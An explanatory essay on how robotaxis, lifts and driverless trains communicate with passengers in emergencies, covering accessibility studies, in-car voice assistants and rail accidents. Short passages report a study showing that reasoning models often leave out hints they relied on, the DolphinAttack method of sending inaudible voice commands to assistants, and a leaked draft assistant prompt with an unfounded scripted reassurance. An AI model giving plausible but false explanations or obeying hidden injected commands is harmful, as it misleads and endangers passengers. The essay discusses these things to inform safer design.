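In December 2025, a woman on her way to hospital in San Francisco gave birth in a Waymo and got help without having to ask for it. *California woman gives birth inside self-driving Waymo taxi* (Norman, 2025) reports that rider support staff noticed unusual activity, contacted 911 and called her. The Los Angeles Times, citing NBC News, reports that the vehicle detected the activity. The difference matters because software could watch every car, whereas a person who happened to be looking at the right video might not be looking next time. Labour is also easier to notice than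 many other emergencies, since a passenger who slumps quietly in the seat may not look unusual.

David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, argues that its cars can be safer in an emergency than a taxi whose driver may not know how to respond. A trained remote agent may well call an ambulance sooner and describe the problem better. But the agent cannot start chest compressions or clear a blocked airway, which an untrained taxi driver can at least try while a 911 dispatcher explains how.

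After examining companies' plans to carry passengers in driverless cars in London, the London Assembly's Transport Committee concluded in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) that it had heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion. Even a clear reply may be misleading when a passenger is being coerced. A passenger whose companion is threatening them may tell the agent that everything is fine because the companion can hear the conversation over the speakers.

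### What blind passengers asked for

*Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) examined what blind and low-vision people would need from a driverless car. The 16 participants, recruited in Australia, had an average age of 56, and seven were totally blind. They rode through real traffic in groups of up to three, in an eight-seat van whose human driver kept silent to imitate an automated system. The researchers interviewed each group before, during and after the ride.

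Participants wanted the car to tell them about its progress, such as the next turn, the street names and the time left. After sudden braking, they wanted to be able to ask "what just happened?" One recalled how much it had helped when a human companion explained that another car had pulled out. They also wanted to be able to ask for a different route around an accident.

They worried more about getting out of the car than about riding in it. They wanted to know whether the doors were locked, where to find the handle and what was outside, since the car might stop with a pole next to the door. One asked how a blind passenger would get out if the doors stayed locked after a crash. Another feared walking into an automatic door that had opened unexpectedly.

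They did not want constant commentary. Several found it stressful, and two felt that descriptions of things they couldn't see or act on would be almost like mockery. Most preferred speech to seat vibrations, which they would have to learn to interpret, but they acknowledged that speech fails in a noisy car or for someone who is both deaf and blind.

Waymo already offers an optional setting, Assistive Audio, that gives more spoken information during the ride, including why the car is giving way. This provides some of what the participants asked for. A passenger who wants an explanation of something the setting does not mention would need to reach a person or a speech assistant with information about what the car has just done. One participant suggested connecting the car's cameras to Aira, a service whose staff describe a blind person's surroundings over the phone.

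The study is good evidence of what these passengers want, but it cannot show whether any particular message would get them out of a car in an emergency. The participants knew a human was driving, and nothing went wrong during the ride. Ma and colleagues also point out that all the participants came from one city, could get to the study in person and had not lost their sight recently. Before the ride, the researchers showed them a promotional video in which the head of a charity for blind people explained why she rides with Waymo. This may have encouraged some of the initial "faith" in driverless cars that the study found.

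### Passengers who need text, another language or a hand

A passenger who is deaf or cannot speak can chat with Waymo's staff through the Waymo app. Every passenger can use the call button on the car's screen, but it opens a voice line. A deaf person travelling with a friend who booked the ride may therefore have to borrow the friend's phone to ask for help. If staff start the conversation over the speakers, they may not realise that the passenger cannot hear them.

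Waymo's app is available in seven languages, but in January 2026 the in-car screens and messages were available only in English, Spanish and Chinese. The car takes its language from the phone of the person who booked. This is convenient for someone travelling alone, but a Spanish speaker gets English if an English-speaking friend booked the ride. Tandon and colleagues add that passengers with cognitive disabilities may need simpler instructions, which would probably also help people who don't know the language well.

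Some passengers understand what staff ask them to do but need physical help to do it. The London Assembly found that the cars on trial in London could not take wheelchairs, and that companies planned to run them with no driver to help older or disabled people get in safely. In the United States, Waymo's app lets wheelchair users book an accessible van with a human driver instead.

Physical help is also hard to plan for. Tandon and colleagues give the example of a car that correctly parks beside a kerb ramp but does not recognise that construction equipment is blocking the ramp. A wheelchair user may see the problem but needs a way to tell the car to stop elsewhere.

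### Children travelling alone

In California, Waymo requires account holders to be at least 18 and allows minors to ride only with an adult account holder. Some parents ignore this. The Service Employees International Union's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), filed against Waymo with the state regulator, reprints a New York Times story about Alexis Munoz, a 13-year-old who rides home from school alone. Her mother had tried Uber and Lyft, but drivers tended to cancel when they learned the passenger was a minor. Her mother preferred Waymo because there was no stranger in the car.

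That is a real advantage, but the driver who cancelled was also enforcing the age rule. Uber's 2016 plan for California, which the union includes in the same appendix, allowed drivers to ask passengers their age. It even described a hypothetical case in which a driver met a child alone late at night, decided it was safest to take the child home, and reported the trip afterwards. A robotaxi has nobody present to make that decision.

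The rule also gives a child a reason not to call for help. A 13-year-old who presses the support button may reveal that she is travelling alone, and Waymo may then close the account. A service that openly accepted teenagers could offer them staff trained to help children and a way to bring a parent into the call. Strict age checks might keep children out, but they would also affect adults. Uber argued in 2016 that checking identity documents on every trip would expose personal information and exclude people without documents.

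### Cameras, microphones and privacy

When passengers do not answer, staff can use the cabin camera to see whether anyone is in the car, whether they are moving and sometimes what they are doing. Breathing is harder to see, because it moves the chest by only about a centimetre, and a coat or a dark cabin can hide that. A microphone might pick up snoring, but staff could not safely conclude from the sound alone that the passenger is asleep, because people whose hearts have stopped sometimes gasp in a way that others mistake for snoring.

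Staff can also misread what they see. In July 2026 a Waymo employee watching two teenagers in San Mateo, California, reportedly mistook a toy that fires gel beads for a real gun. Los Cerritos Community News' *Robotaxi Becomes Robocop* (2026) reports that the company immobilised the car in a car park and called the police, who detained two 15-year-olds. Someone sitting in the car might have recognised the toy. Calling the police was understandable, since waiting to make sure could have been fatal if the gun had been real, but a police response to a suspected gun can also be dangerous for a teenager holding a toy.

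These stories cannot show how often cameras work. A birth or a police stop makes the news, but if nobody spots a quiet medical emergency on camera, it may never be recorded as a camera failure. To measure accuracy, an operator would have to compare what staff thought they saw with what crews found, including on trips where staff raised no alarm.

This protection takes away some of the passengers' privacy. Waymo also uses its cabin cameras to check for dirt, find lost property, enforce its rules and improve its products, so passengers cannot agree to their use in emergencies alone. An operator could limit the intrusion by letting staff see live video only after a crash, a call for help or a failure to get out at the destination. That would be enough for most sleeping passengers, but staff might have missed the birth, which happened while the woman was still on her way to hospital. A reasonable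 compromise would be software that monitored the whole trip and showed staff the video only when it detected something unusual, provided that it did not raise alarms too often.

### Two senses, and what silence means

Speech, text, light and touch each fail for some passengers, so an important message should use at least two of them. Waymo's cars confirm a request to pull over both on the screen and aloud, and they warn in both ways if a cyclist is approaching as the passenger opens the door. A deaf passenger who is asleep would miss both, so a wake-up alarm should also use bright light or a vibrating seat. Blind participants in the Australian study disliked a constant stream of information, which is a good reason to keep the second channel for messages the passenger needs to act on.

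Passengers also need more than one way to reply. Someone who cannot speak could press "yes" or "no" on the screen, or nod at the camera if staff are watching. Lift alarms also have to let people reply without speaking. Buttons can also help passengers who speak another language, if each answer has a clear picture beside it.

If there is still no reply, staff should not assume that the passenger has agreed or is safe. The right response depends on what staff asked. Zoox's staff confirm a pull-over request over the car's audio, but a deaf passenger may not answer. The passenger has already asked to stop by pressing the button, so staff should let the car pull over. After a collision, Waymo's staff ask whether anyone is injured. If nobody answers, they should try the screen and the camera, and send help unless they can see that everyone is all right.

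## Would a vehicle that talks close the gap?

Some robotaxis now have a voice assistant in the cabin. For passengers who can speak, it seems the obvious replacement for the missing driver, but how much it replaces depends on what the passenger can use it for:

- **Explanation:** the passenger asks why the car has stopped, and the car gives the reason.
- **Report:** the passenger gives the car a fact, such as "the road is flooded".
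- **Instruction:** the passenger asks for an action, such as "pull over".

Explanations help a passenger understand what the car is doing. Passengers' reports give the driving system information its sensors may have missed, and their instructions change what the car does. An assistant can handle one of these well and still be useless for the other two.

### From a sentence to a change of course

Speech has to pass through several steps before it affects the driving, and each can fail:

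| Step | "Why have we stopped?" | "The road is flooded" | "Pull over" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the words | Music drowns out the question | "Flooded" becomes "crowded" | A line from a film counts as a request |
| Interpreting them | The answer concerns an earlier stop | The software cannot tell which road the passenger means | The software looks for a new destination instead of a kerb |
| Checking for safety and truth | The driving data do not support the answer | The system dismisses the report because the water looks like wet tarmac | The system accepts a stopping place on a blind bend |
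| Changing the plan | Not needed | The car slows down but stays on the flooded road | The request arrives after the last safe place |
| Confirming aloud | The passenger takes a guess for a fact | The car announces a new route that it never takes | The car announces a stop that never comes |

Suppose that each of the five steps works 98% of the time, independently of the others. A spoken request then succeeds in about 90% of cases:

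*0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90*

A spoken confirmation lets the passenger notice a failure and try again. If the second attempt were independent of the first, 99% of requests would succeed within two attempts. In practice, a noisy cabin or an unfamiliar accent will often cause both attempts to fail.

A draft of Waymo's assistant shows how easily a vehicle that talks can misinterpret a passenger. In *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt* (Wong, 2025), Jane Manchun Wong published a system prompt of more than 1,200 lines that she had found in the code of Waymo's app. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a company gives a language model before any conversation begins. This one lists "stop" on its own among the phrases for switching the assistant off. If a passenger had shouted "Stop!" at the car, the assistant might therefore have explained which button ends the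 conversation. Separate rules covered longer requests, such as "can you stop here?", which the assistant answered by pointing to the pull-over button.

Speech can also be slow. The draft assistant started when the passenger pressed a button, and it opened with a greeting. If the press takes one second, the greeting two, the request two, the processing one and a confirming question three, nine seconds pass before the driving system receives anything, and a car at 50 km/h covers 125 metres. A passenger who can see a pull-over button would do better to press it. Speech is more useful to someone who cannot see or reach the screen.

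To avoid delaying a stop, the car could begin looking for a stopping place while it asks the passenger to confirm, because it can easily abandon the search. It makes more sense to ask first when the passenger wants the car to speed up or change lanes.

### What today's assistants can reach

Waymo put Gemini, Google's AI assistant, into its new Ojai vehicles in the summer of 2026. Passengers can use it to set the temperature, find a coffee shop or hear about a monument. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), they can also ask it to pull over, but it has no other control over movement or routing and "does not have access to real-time driving data". Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes Gemini as operating "entirely independently" of the driving system.

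The assistant can pass only one kind of instruction to the driving system, and it cannot access the reason the car has braked. It also stays inactive until the passenger presses its icon, which protects privacy but prevents anyone from activating it by shouting.

The pull-over request is an improvement on Wong's draft. That version had functions for controlling the lights, music, temperature and fan, finding the car's location, and calling rider support, but none for stopping the car or passing a fact about the road to the driving system. If a passenger reported that something in the car was broken, the assistant was supposed to recommend leaving feedback in the app after the ride. In an emergency, it was supposed to direct the passenger to the Support button or 911. A Waymo spokesperson told TechCrunch at the time that some of the features might never reach riders, so the draft is better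 evidence of how Waymo's designers divided the work than of how the finished assistant behaves.

Tesla has promised to let people command its cars by talking to Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In June 2026 Musk, who is also Tesla's chief executive, told a customer who wanted this that he expected it in about three months, according to techAU's *Direct your Tesla using your voice like your personal driver* (2026). In July Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, answered a similar request with "Working on it", according to *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In private Teslas, people could already add stops and change the navigation route by talking to Grok.

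When the Cybercab began carrying paying passengers in September, Grok controlled the climate, videos and music. If a passenger wanted to change the destination, Grok sent a notification to their phone, where they made the change by hand. International Business Times Australia's *Tesla Tells Cybercab Riders to Talk to Grok* (2026) quotes Musk as calling full voice control of the vehicle "just a bit too early".

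In October Tesla gave Grok new functions, none of which involved driving. Infobae's *Tesla activó un asistente de IA que hace compras y envía mensajes* (2026) reports that passengers throughout the robotaxi fleet could now ask it to send emails, arrange meetings or order coffee, and that one journalist used it to add laundry detergent to his Amazon basket. The release notes for version 15 of Tesla's driving software, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list no spoken driving commands. That version went to private owners who must supervise the car, so robotaxis may get voice control on a different schedule. But five months after Musk's promise, robotaxi passengers apparently still had to press a button to make the car pull over.

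That order of development makes some sense, because a passenger can take detergent out of a shopping basket, but a wrong turn into a closed lane may be impossible to undo. Tandon and colleagues describe obeying spoken commands in real time as an unsolved problem for automated vehicles in general.

### A true report and a plausible story

Suppose a robotaxi stops in the middle of a street, and the passenger asks why. An assistant without access to the car's driving data could still answer "We're giving way to a pedestrian", because that is a common reason for cars to stop. The answer might be right, but the assistant would give it just as fluently if the car had stopped because a sensor had failed.

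A true report of why the car stopped has to come from whatever made it stop. In a system with separate stages for sensing and planning, the planner can record which object or rule kept the car from going forward. Simple software can then turn that record into a sentence such as "Stopped for a pedestrian on the left," which changes when the cause changes. An emergency landing system for light aircraft can give spoken guidance in the same way, using prepared phrases tied to what the system is doing.

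Explaining a decision is harder for driving systems in which one large neural network turns camera images into steering and braking, because no single part of the network's calculations is the reason for what the car does. Engineers can still test a proposed explanation by replaying the scene with one thing changed. If the explanation is that the car stopped for a pedestrian, they can remove the pedestrian. If the car then drives on, the pedestrian probably mattered. If it still stops, the explanation is false or incomplete. A red light might have been enough to stop the car on its own, so the engineers would also need to replay the scene with both the pedestrian and the light removed.

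Having the language model do the driving would not guarantee truthful explanations either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions and measured how often a model that used a hint mentioned it in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better, and the questions had nothing to do with driving, but the result is a good reason to test a car's explanations by changing the scene instead of trusting them because they sound sensible.

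A car can also accurately report why it stopped even when it has misread the street. If it mistakes a life-size advertisement for a person and reports that it "stopped for a pedestrian", the passenger can see the advertisement and correct the error, provided the car can accept corrections. A made-up reason would send the passenger looking for the wrong thing.

Waymo's draft barred the assistant from explaining or commenting on what the driving system was doing at that moment, and from making up an answer when it lacked data. This is the right rule for an assistant without driving data. However, the draft also included a scripted reply for nervous passengers who said something like "That seems close", assuring them that the driving system "sees all around the vehicle" and keeps a safe distance.

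The assistant could not have known whether that was true at the time. If a passenger had used it while the car was heading into a closed construction lane, as Elliot Slade's did, it would have given the same reply. Reassurance is kind to someone who is nervous for no reason, but it can also persuade a passenger who has noticed a real hazard to keep quiet. The assistant would be less soothing but more honest if it said, "I can't see what the driving system has detected; shall I call support?"

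### What experiments have found

The best-known early experiment is *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015) by Koo, Kwac and colleagues at Stanford. They put 64 people in a driving simulator in which the car braked by itself to avoid a collision. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard neither.

The drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Drivers preferred to hear the reason, and it led to better driving. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings about the experience. The participants had a steering wheel, so a good explanation could improve their driving. Robotaxi passengers don't drive, so the preference for reasons probably applies to them better than the driving results do. Blind passengers in the Australian study also wanted to know what had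 just happened after sudden braking.

*What Did My Car Say?* (2025), by Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, examined how errors in an automated car's explanations affect people's views of it. The 232 participants watched simulated drives. When the explanations contained errors, people felt less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanation. They also rated the car's driving ability lower, although the driving was identical. The effect was stronger when the error was more serious or the situation more dangerous.

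This gives companies a limited reason to make explanations accurate, because participants could mark down only the errors they noticed. Passengers would not mark down a plausible but false explanation of something they couldn't see, or a vague phrase about safety being the top priority. So a company cannot use satisfaction ratings to tell whether its explanations are true.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) described Talk2Drive, an early road trial of spoken instructions, in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*. A language model turned a person's words into instructions that the car's driving software could carry out. It could handle direct requests such as "can you drive faster" and hints such as "I am really in a hurry now". The researchers tested it on a real car in motorway, junction and parking scenarios, with a human driver who could take over.

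The Talk2Drive study used the rate of takeovers to measure drivers' trust. Talk2Drive lowered that rate in all three scenarios, and adding a memory of each person's preferences reduced it by up to a further 65.2%. This is decent evidence that a language model can adapt the driving style to what people want. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because a driver may be slow to take over from a car that is doing what they asked. A test for driverless use would need to include passengers who make bad requests and count how often the car refuses.

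### Reasons not to obey

Passengers make bad requests for ordinary reasons. A visitor may be sure the car has missed a turning when it is avoiding a closed road, and a drunk passenger may want to get out on a bridge. Two people in the back may disagree about where to go. Some passengers will give false instructions for fun, especially if a video of the result might become popular.

The voice a vehicle hears may not belong to a passenger. It could come from a phone playing a film or from someone at an open window. In *DolphinAttack* (2017), researchers at Zhejiang University showed that an attacker can also send commands that people cannot hear. They placed spoken words on an ultrasonic signal, which the microphone's own electronics turned back into speech that the software recognised. The method worked on Siri, Alexa and other assistants, and the researchers used it to manipulate an Audi's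 navigation system. Manufacturers can filter out much of this, but the passenger would not know that a hidden command had arrived.

Waymo requires passengers to press the screen before the assistant listens. This blocks many accidental and hidden commands, but it also makes the assistant less useful to people who cannot reach the screen. As a compromise, a vehicle could listen constantly for a few safety phrases such as "pull over" and require a press for everything else. Passengers would then have to accept a microphone that is always on.

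The person who booked the ride may not be the one speaking, since a friend or a child may be in the car too. Tesla signs passengers out of Grok when they leave, which stops the next rider from seeing their messages or shopping but doesn't control who uses the account during the ride. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab and Robotaxi's real advantage won't be the ride service*, an otherwise enthusiastic opinion piece, asks how Grok will handle "a voice it shouldn't trust". This is already a concern when a speaker can spend money, and it would be more serious if the speaker could also steer the car.

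### A graded rule

A car could deal with most of these risks by treating facts and instructions differently:

1. Always accept information, as evidence to check.
2. Carry out requests only within the safety limits that would apply anyway.
3. If passengers disagree, let a request to stop outrank a request to go.

Accepting information does not mean believing it. Suppose that on a rainy day one stretch of road in 1,000 is flooded. Passengers report 80% of real floods and wrongly report one on 0.2% of the other stretches. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule shows how far a report should change the car's estimate:

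*odds after = odds before × (chance of a report if flooded ÷ chance if not)*

*odds after = (1 ÷ 999) × (0.8 ÷ 0.002) ≈ 0.4*

Odds of 0.4 correspond to a probability of about 29%, which is too low to justify closing the road but high enough to justify slowing down and looking for standing water. If a passenger in another car independently reports the same flood, the probability rises above 99%. But the two passengers could be friends playing a prank, in which case their reports are not independent, so the operator should still check before diverting a whole fleet.

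A car can act readily on a passenger's warning, but it should get confirmation from its sensors or from staff before a passenger's word makes it less careful. A mistaken report of a flood delays the car by a minute, while a mistaken report that the water is shallow may lead the car to drive into it.

Requests to stop rank higher for a similar reason. An unwanted stop at a kerb usually delays the trip by a few minutes, but a passenger who is choking or frightened may suffer much more if the car drives on. The safety limits still apply, so on a motorway the car should stop at the next safe place and tell the passenger roughly how long that will take.

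The rule is harder to apply to a rider like Amina, whose robotaxi could not leave because two men were standing in front of it. If she told the car they were threatening her, it could make sure the doors were locked and connect her to staff without her having to find a button. That would be useful, though Amina did reach staff, who could already see the men.

If she asked the car to go, its safety limits would still stop it from driving at the men. It might reverse a few metres if nothing was behind it, or leave through a small gap at walking pace instead of waiting for its usual clearance. At a red light with another car close behind, it would probably have to stay where it was, even if she could explain the danger.

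Ranking "stop" above "go" could help an attacker, because one of the men might shout "stop" through the window just as the road cleared. The car should count only requests from inside the cabin, and it would need several microphones or a press on the screen to tell where a request came from. That check would fail if the attacker were inside, since they could ask the car to stop in a deserted street while the other passenger begged it to keep going.

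Once someone has reported a threat, if passengers disagree about a request to stop, the car should drive to the nearest place with people around while staff join the conversation. A malicious passenger could exploit this exception by inventing a threat to delay a stop that someone else needs. A time limit of a minute or two would limit the delay, and a report of fire or sudden illness should override the exception. Even so, staff will sometimes have to decide whom to believe from a few seconds of shouting.

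### Signals without words

People have long directed horses without conversation, and *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (2003), a NASA report by Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, proposed the horse and rider as a model for automated vehicles. A horse finds its footing and avoids trees without instructions. The rider sets the direction and feels through the reins and saddle when the horse hesitates. The rider can tighten the reins to control the horse closely or loosen them to give it more freedom. Both can signal to each other continuously without words.

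The comparison to a horse and rider suits a vehicle with a steering wheel or stick that can push back against a person's hand. It suits a robotaxi less well because the passenger has no controls to hold, has usually had no training, and may never ride in the same car again. A horse also feels its rider tense up, but the driving system gets no signal when a passenger grips the seat.

Drivers can guide private Teslas to some extent without speaking. IT之家 reports that switching on the turn signal early sometimes gets the driving software to take a different route. Tesla has also announced a feature that lets drivers point at a spot on the screen, which the car will then try to reach, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD's Reality View will get a 'point and go' feature soon* (2026). Pointing could identify a particular parking space or stretch of kerb more precisely than most spoken descriptions.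 The driver must supervise throughout, so a robotaxi without one would need its own check that the chosen spot is safe.

Passengers can already learn a good deal from the way a car moves. A car travelling at 40 km/h that brakes gently to stop at a crossing, at 1.5 m/s², starts to slow about 41 metres away. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it can wait until it is about 15 metres away. A passenger in the gently braking car therefore feels it respond more than two seconds sooner. If the car usually slows early, its failure to do so is a warning, although it may come too late for the passenger to do much about it.

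Passengers can feel that the car has reacted to something but not what it reacted to, because braking for a child feels the same as braking for a shadow. Lights and tones can't convey much detail either. A chime can warn passengers that the car is about to move off, which may stop someone opening a door, but few people will remember what six different chimes mean.

A display of the planned path is more informative. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a floating arrow that shows which roundabout exit the car intends to take. The arrow is part of Reality View, Tesla's new overhead view of the car and its surroundings. A passenger who knows the exit is closed could see the mistake before the car makes the turn, but would then need a way to correct it.

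Such a display, like a spoken explanation, may be inaccurate. According to Teslarati, the same model that steers the car generates the picture, so the path on the screen should be close to the car's planned path. But the scenery is AI-generated video. The reviewer in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) found it convincing until a road sign came into view, and noticed some lag. A delay of half a second would put the picture seven metres behind a car travelling at 50 km/h. More seriously, a passenger cannot tell whether a lane looks empty on the screen because the car detected nothing in it or because the model left something out.

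Ordinary camera pictures would help with that. In October 2026, Dan Burkland, whose Tesla had circled the car park in Austin, asked for a way to view the Cybercab's rear and side cameras "for peace of mind". A Tesla engineer replied that it was in development. A camera picture shows what is in the street but not how the driving system has interpreted it. Drawing the planned path over the picture would let the passenger compare the two.

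Without words, a passenger can learn where the car is going and often that it has detected something. The passenger can also request a stop or point to a place. Language is needed to convey causes, conditions and anything that neither the screen nor the sensors show. A button could convey "pull over", but neither a button nor a gesture on a map could convey "pull over after the tunnel, my daughter is going to be sick".

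## How do driverless trains, lifts and aircraft handle the same problem?

Lifts and metro trains have carried people without a driver for decades, with very little conversation. A lift has an alarm button and a voice line, and a driverless train adds cameras and a control room. More recently, a few aircraft have become able to fly or land with no pilot at the controls. As in a robotaxi, the person who notices trouble may be unable to do much about it, but shafts, tracks and runways make the problem easier than on a street.

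### Lifts

Early passenger lifts had attendants, who moved the car with a lever or a rope, lined it up with the floor and worked the gates. Engineers had push-button lifts running by the 1890s, but large buildings kept their attendants for another half-century. In September 1945 a strike by lift attendants and other building workers stopped much of Manhattan's office work, which gave owners a good reason to do without attendants. Most of the attendant's job was gradually automated, with cars that levelled themselves and doors that had to close before the car could move.

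Passengers had also relied on the attendant for help when the lift got stuck. The earliest replacement was an alarm bell, which helped only if somebody in the building heard it. Modern standards require a voice connection to people whose job is to answer.

The European standard for lift alarms is EN 81-28. Once a passenger presses the alarm button, the equipment must connect them to a rescue service and let both sides talk, with no further action by the passenger. It must keep working for at least an hour after a power cut and place a test call at least every three days. It may ignore a press while the car is at a floor with its doors open, which filters out many pranks. Under the accompanying guidance, rescuers should reach the lift within about an hour.

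A related accessibility standard, EN 81-70, deals with passengers who cannot hear. One lit symbol shows that the alarm has been sent and another shows that someone has answered. An induction loop sends the responder's voice to hearing aids.

The American code, ASME A17.1, goes further. If nobody acknowledges a call within 45 seconds, the equipment must pass it to another staffed location. The 2019 edition added requirements for people who cannot hear or speak. Staff must be able to display text messages in the car, the passenger must be able to answer yes or no without speaking, and a camera must let staff see anyone on the car floor, including someone who has collapsed. States adopt new editions at different times, and older lifts often keep their original equipment, so many American lifts still have only a voice line.

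Such a simple channel is enough because a stuck lift is usually safe where it is. Springs clamp the brake when the power fails, several ropes hold the car, and a separate device grips the guide rails if the car descends too fast. Passengers are normally safest waiting inside, since climbing out between floors is far more dangerous. Rescuers have time to take an hour to arrive if any harm is many hours away. They only need to know that somebody is stuck and in which lift, and the equipment can identify the lift by itself.

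That reasoning fails when the emergency is inside the lift car or there is smoke in the shaft. A passenger having a heart attack cannot wait an hour, and a clear voice line cannot open the doors. In those cases a lift is no better than a robotaxi, and arguably worse, because a passer-by cannot break a window to get in.

### How a train runs with nobody on board

Railway engineers distinguish four grades of automation by how much of the work staff on the train still do:

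| Grade | Driving | Doors and departure | Emergencies on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A driver, with automatic protection against speeding or passing a stop signal | Staff | Staff |
| 2 | Automatic between stations | A driver in the cab | The driver |
| 3 | Automatic | An attendant on the train | The attendant |
| 4 | Automatic | Automatic or remote | The system and remote staff |

Grade 4 is unattended train operation. Kobe in Japan opened a Grade 4 line in 1981, Lille in France followed in 1983, and Vancouver's SkyTrain began regular service in 1986. London's Docklands Light Railway also runs automatically but keeps an employee on each train. McNeil Management Services' *Independent Review* (2014), an inquiry into two SkyTrain shutdowns, estimated that putting an employee on every SkyTrain would add almost $20 million a year to an operating budget of $107 million.

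On driverless railways, several devices together do the work of an attendant. Passengers can describe a problem over the intercom, and control room staff can use cameras to check it or to look at someone who does not answer. Passengers can also raise the alarm without speaking by using an emergency handle. Platform doors keep people off the track by opening only when a train is standing behind them.

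SkyTrain had no platform doors in 2014, so it used sensors to detect anyone who fell onto the track at a station. Pressure plates on the older line could react to ten pounds of force, which a train could produce by running over a drinks can. After the operator made the sensors more sensitive in late 2013, they produced about 450 alarms a month and almost 275 emergency stops, most of them for objects or birds. An attendant had to check each time. McNeil Management Services worried that staff might be developing a "Cry Wolf" syndrome. The same could happen to robotaxi staff who have to check frequent false warnings.

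If a passenger pulls the emergency handle while the train is still leaving the platform, many systems brake at once, because the passenger may have seen someone caught in a door. Once the train has left the platform, they commonly let it run on to the next station while staff use the intercom and cameras to find out what has happened. Stations have level platforms, exits and room for an ambulance crew, whereas passengers leaving a train in a tunnel may have to climb down beside a live rail in smoke. Nearly 300 people died in Baku in 1995 after a burning metro train stopped in a tunnel.

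Continuing to the next station after a passenger pulls the handle takes little time. SkyTrain's two lines had 33 stations along 49 kilometres in 2014, or about one every 1.5 kilometres. A train averaging 40 km/h covers that distance in about two and a quarter minutes, so if a passenger pulled the handle at a random moment, the train would reach a platform in just over a minute on average. The train's next safe stopping place is also known in advance and will be clear of other vehicles, whereas a robotaxi has to look for somewhere to pull over.

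### The train that left in the wrong direction

On 1 June 2019, a five-car train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line left Shin-Sugita, the end of the line, in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at 25 km/h. Of its 25 passengers, 17 were injured, 12 of whom needed treatment for more than 30 days. The Japan Transport Safety Board's inquiry, *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021), traced the accident to a broken wire.

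The train had one wire for the signal "drive outbound" and another for "drive inbound". Workers at the factory had left a bundle of wires touching the edge of a steel rail in the bodywork without enough protection. Vibration slowly wore through the insulation of the outbound wire, and the rest followed from that:

1. The wire broke during an outbound trip that had begun about an hour before the accident. The motors kept going, because their controller remembered the last direction it had received.
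2. At the far end of the line, the intact wire switched the motors to inbound, and the train returned normally.
3. At Shin-Sugita, the equipment on the ground ordered the train to go outbound. The order could not pass through the broken wire, so the controller kept "inbound" in its memory.
4. The train reported that it was set for outbound travel, because that report came from different wires, which were working.
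5. The ground equipment saw nothing wrong and sent the departure command.

Two protections also failed. The train had a function for detecting backward movement, but it worked only while the direction signal was present, so the same broken wire disabled it. The line also had automatic braking to stop trains overrunning the end of the track, but the train's active antenna was at what should have been its front, so it reached the protected section only as the other end of the train hit the buffer.

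The buffer was meant for impacts of up to 10 km/h. Since energy rises with the square of speed, the train brought this much more:

*(25 ÷ 10)² ≈ 6 times the energy*

A driver would very likely have prevented the crash. The train took about eight seconds to reach 25 km/h and had about 24.5 metres before the buffer. Assuming steady acceleration, a driver who noticed the mistake after two seconds and began braking at 1 m/s² a second and a half later would have stopped the train about 10 metres from where it started.

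A handle that let passengers apply the brakes might also have helped, though less. If a passenger had taken six seconds to notice the problem, find the handle and pull it, the train would still have hit the buffer, but at about 11 km/h. Eight seconds was too short for a call to the control room to prevent the crash, but calling worked well for the rescue. One passenger used a button in the cabin to tell the dispatchers that the train had run backwards and people seemed hurt, and the dispatchers then stopped every other train on the line. Station staff boarded at 20:18, three minutes after the crash, and an ambulance crew arrived at 20:30.

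The Japan Transport Safety Board similarly noted that an unattended train's system has to detect everything a crew would have noticed, whereas the crew of a staffed train can be expected to notice abnormal movement and brake. The designers had not allowed for this. The operator thought the train manufacturer was leading the work of fitting the parts together. The manufacturer said it could not understand all the functions of the automatic driving equipment and that suppliers had kept some details secret.

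The design combined two arrangements that had each worked elsewhere. The line's older trains had separate wires for power and direction but no memory of the last direction. Ordinary trains had the memory, but their motors could not receive power without a direction signal. With both the memory and the separate wires, a train could receive power and go the wrong way.

The board recommended that companies agree on who is responsible for the whole system before design begins, look systematically for hazards, and check the finished design against them. The operator rewired its trains so that they report the direction signal the motors actually receive. The motors now produce power only while that signal is present, and the emergency brake comes on if a train moves without it. The line reopened with drivers, and officials attended the final tests for automatic running only in late August.

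### The passengers who walked

Vancouver's SkyTrain shut down twice in July 2014, for five to six hours each time, with thousands of passengers on board or in stations. The trains stopped as their designers intended, but keeping people inside them caused trouble.

At 4:38 pm on 17 July, trains controlled by one of the system's four main computers stopped after a circuit board failed. Passengers tweeted about it almost immediately, but the control centre did not realise until 4:50 that every train in that area was stationary. The spare boards had the wrong connectors, and staff eventually took one from a training simulator. The computer was working again at 7:50, but staff still had to drive each train by hand to a point where the computer could recognise it.

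Four days later, an electrician working on a power panel caused a short circuit with an uninsulated screwdriver. The control room lost its lights, phones, radio, cameras and loudspeaker system. One monitor showed that the trains were still running, but staff assumed they had stopped. Thirteen minutes later, staff reset the main switch to restore these systems. That cut power to the train control computers, and nearly 60 trains stopped where they were.

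If the staff had known the trains were moving, they could have used a software routine to bring them all to stations before resetting the switch. This was the reverse of the usual oversight gap, because the staff could stop the trains safely but no longer knew what the trains were doing.

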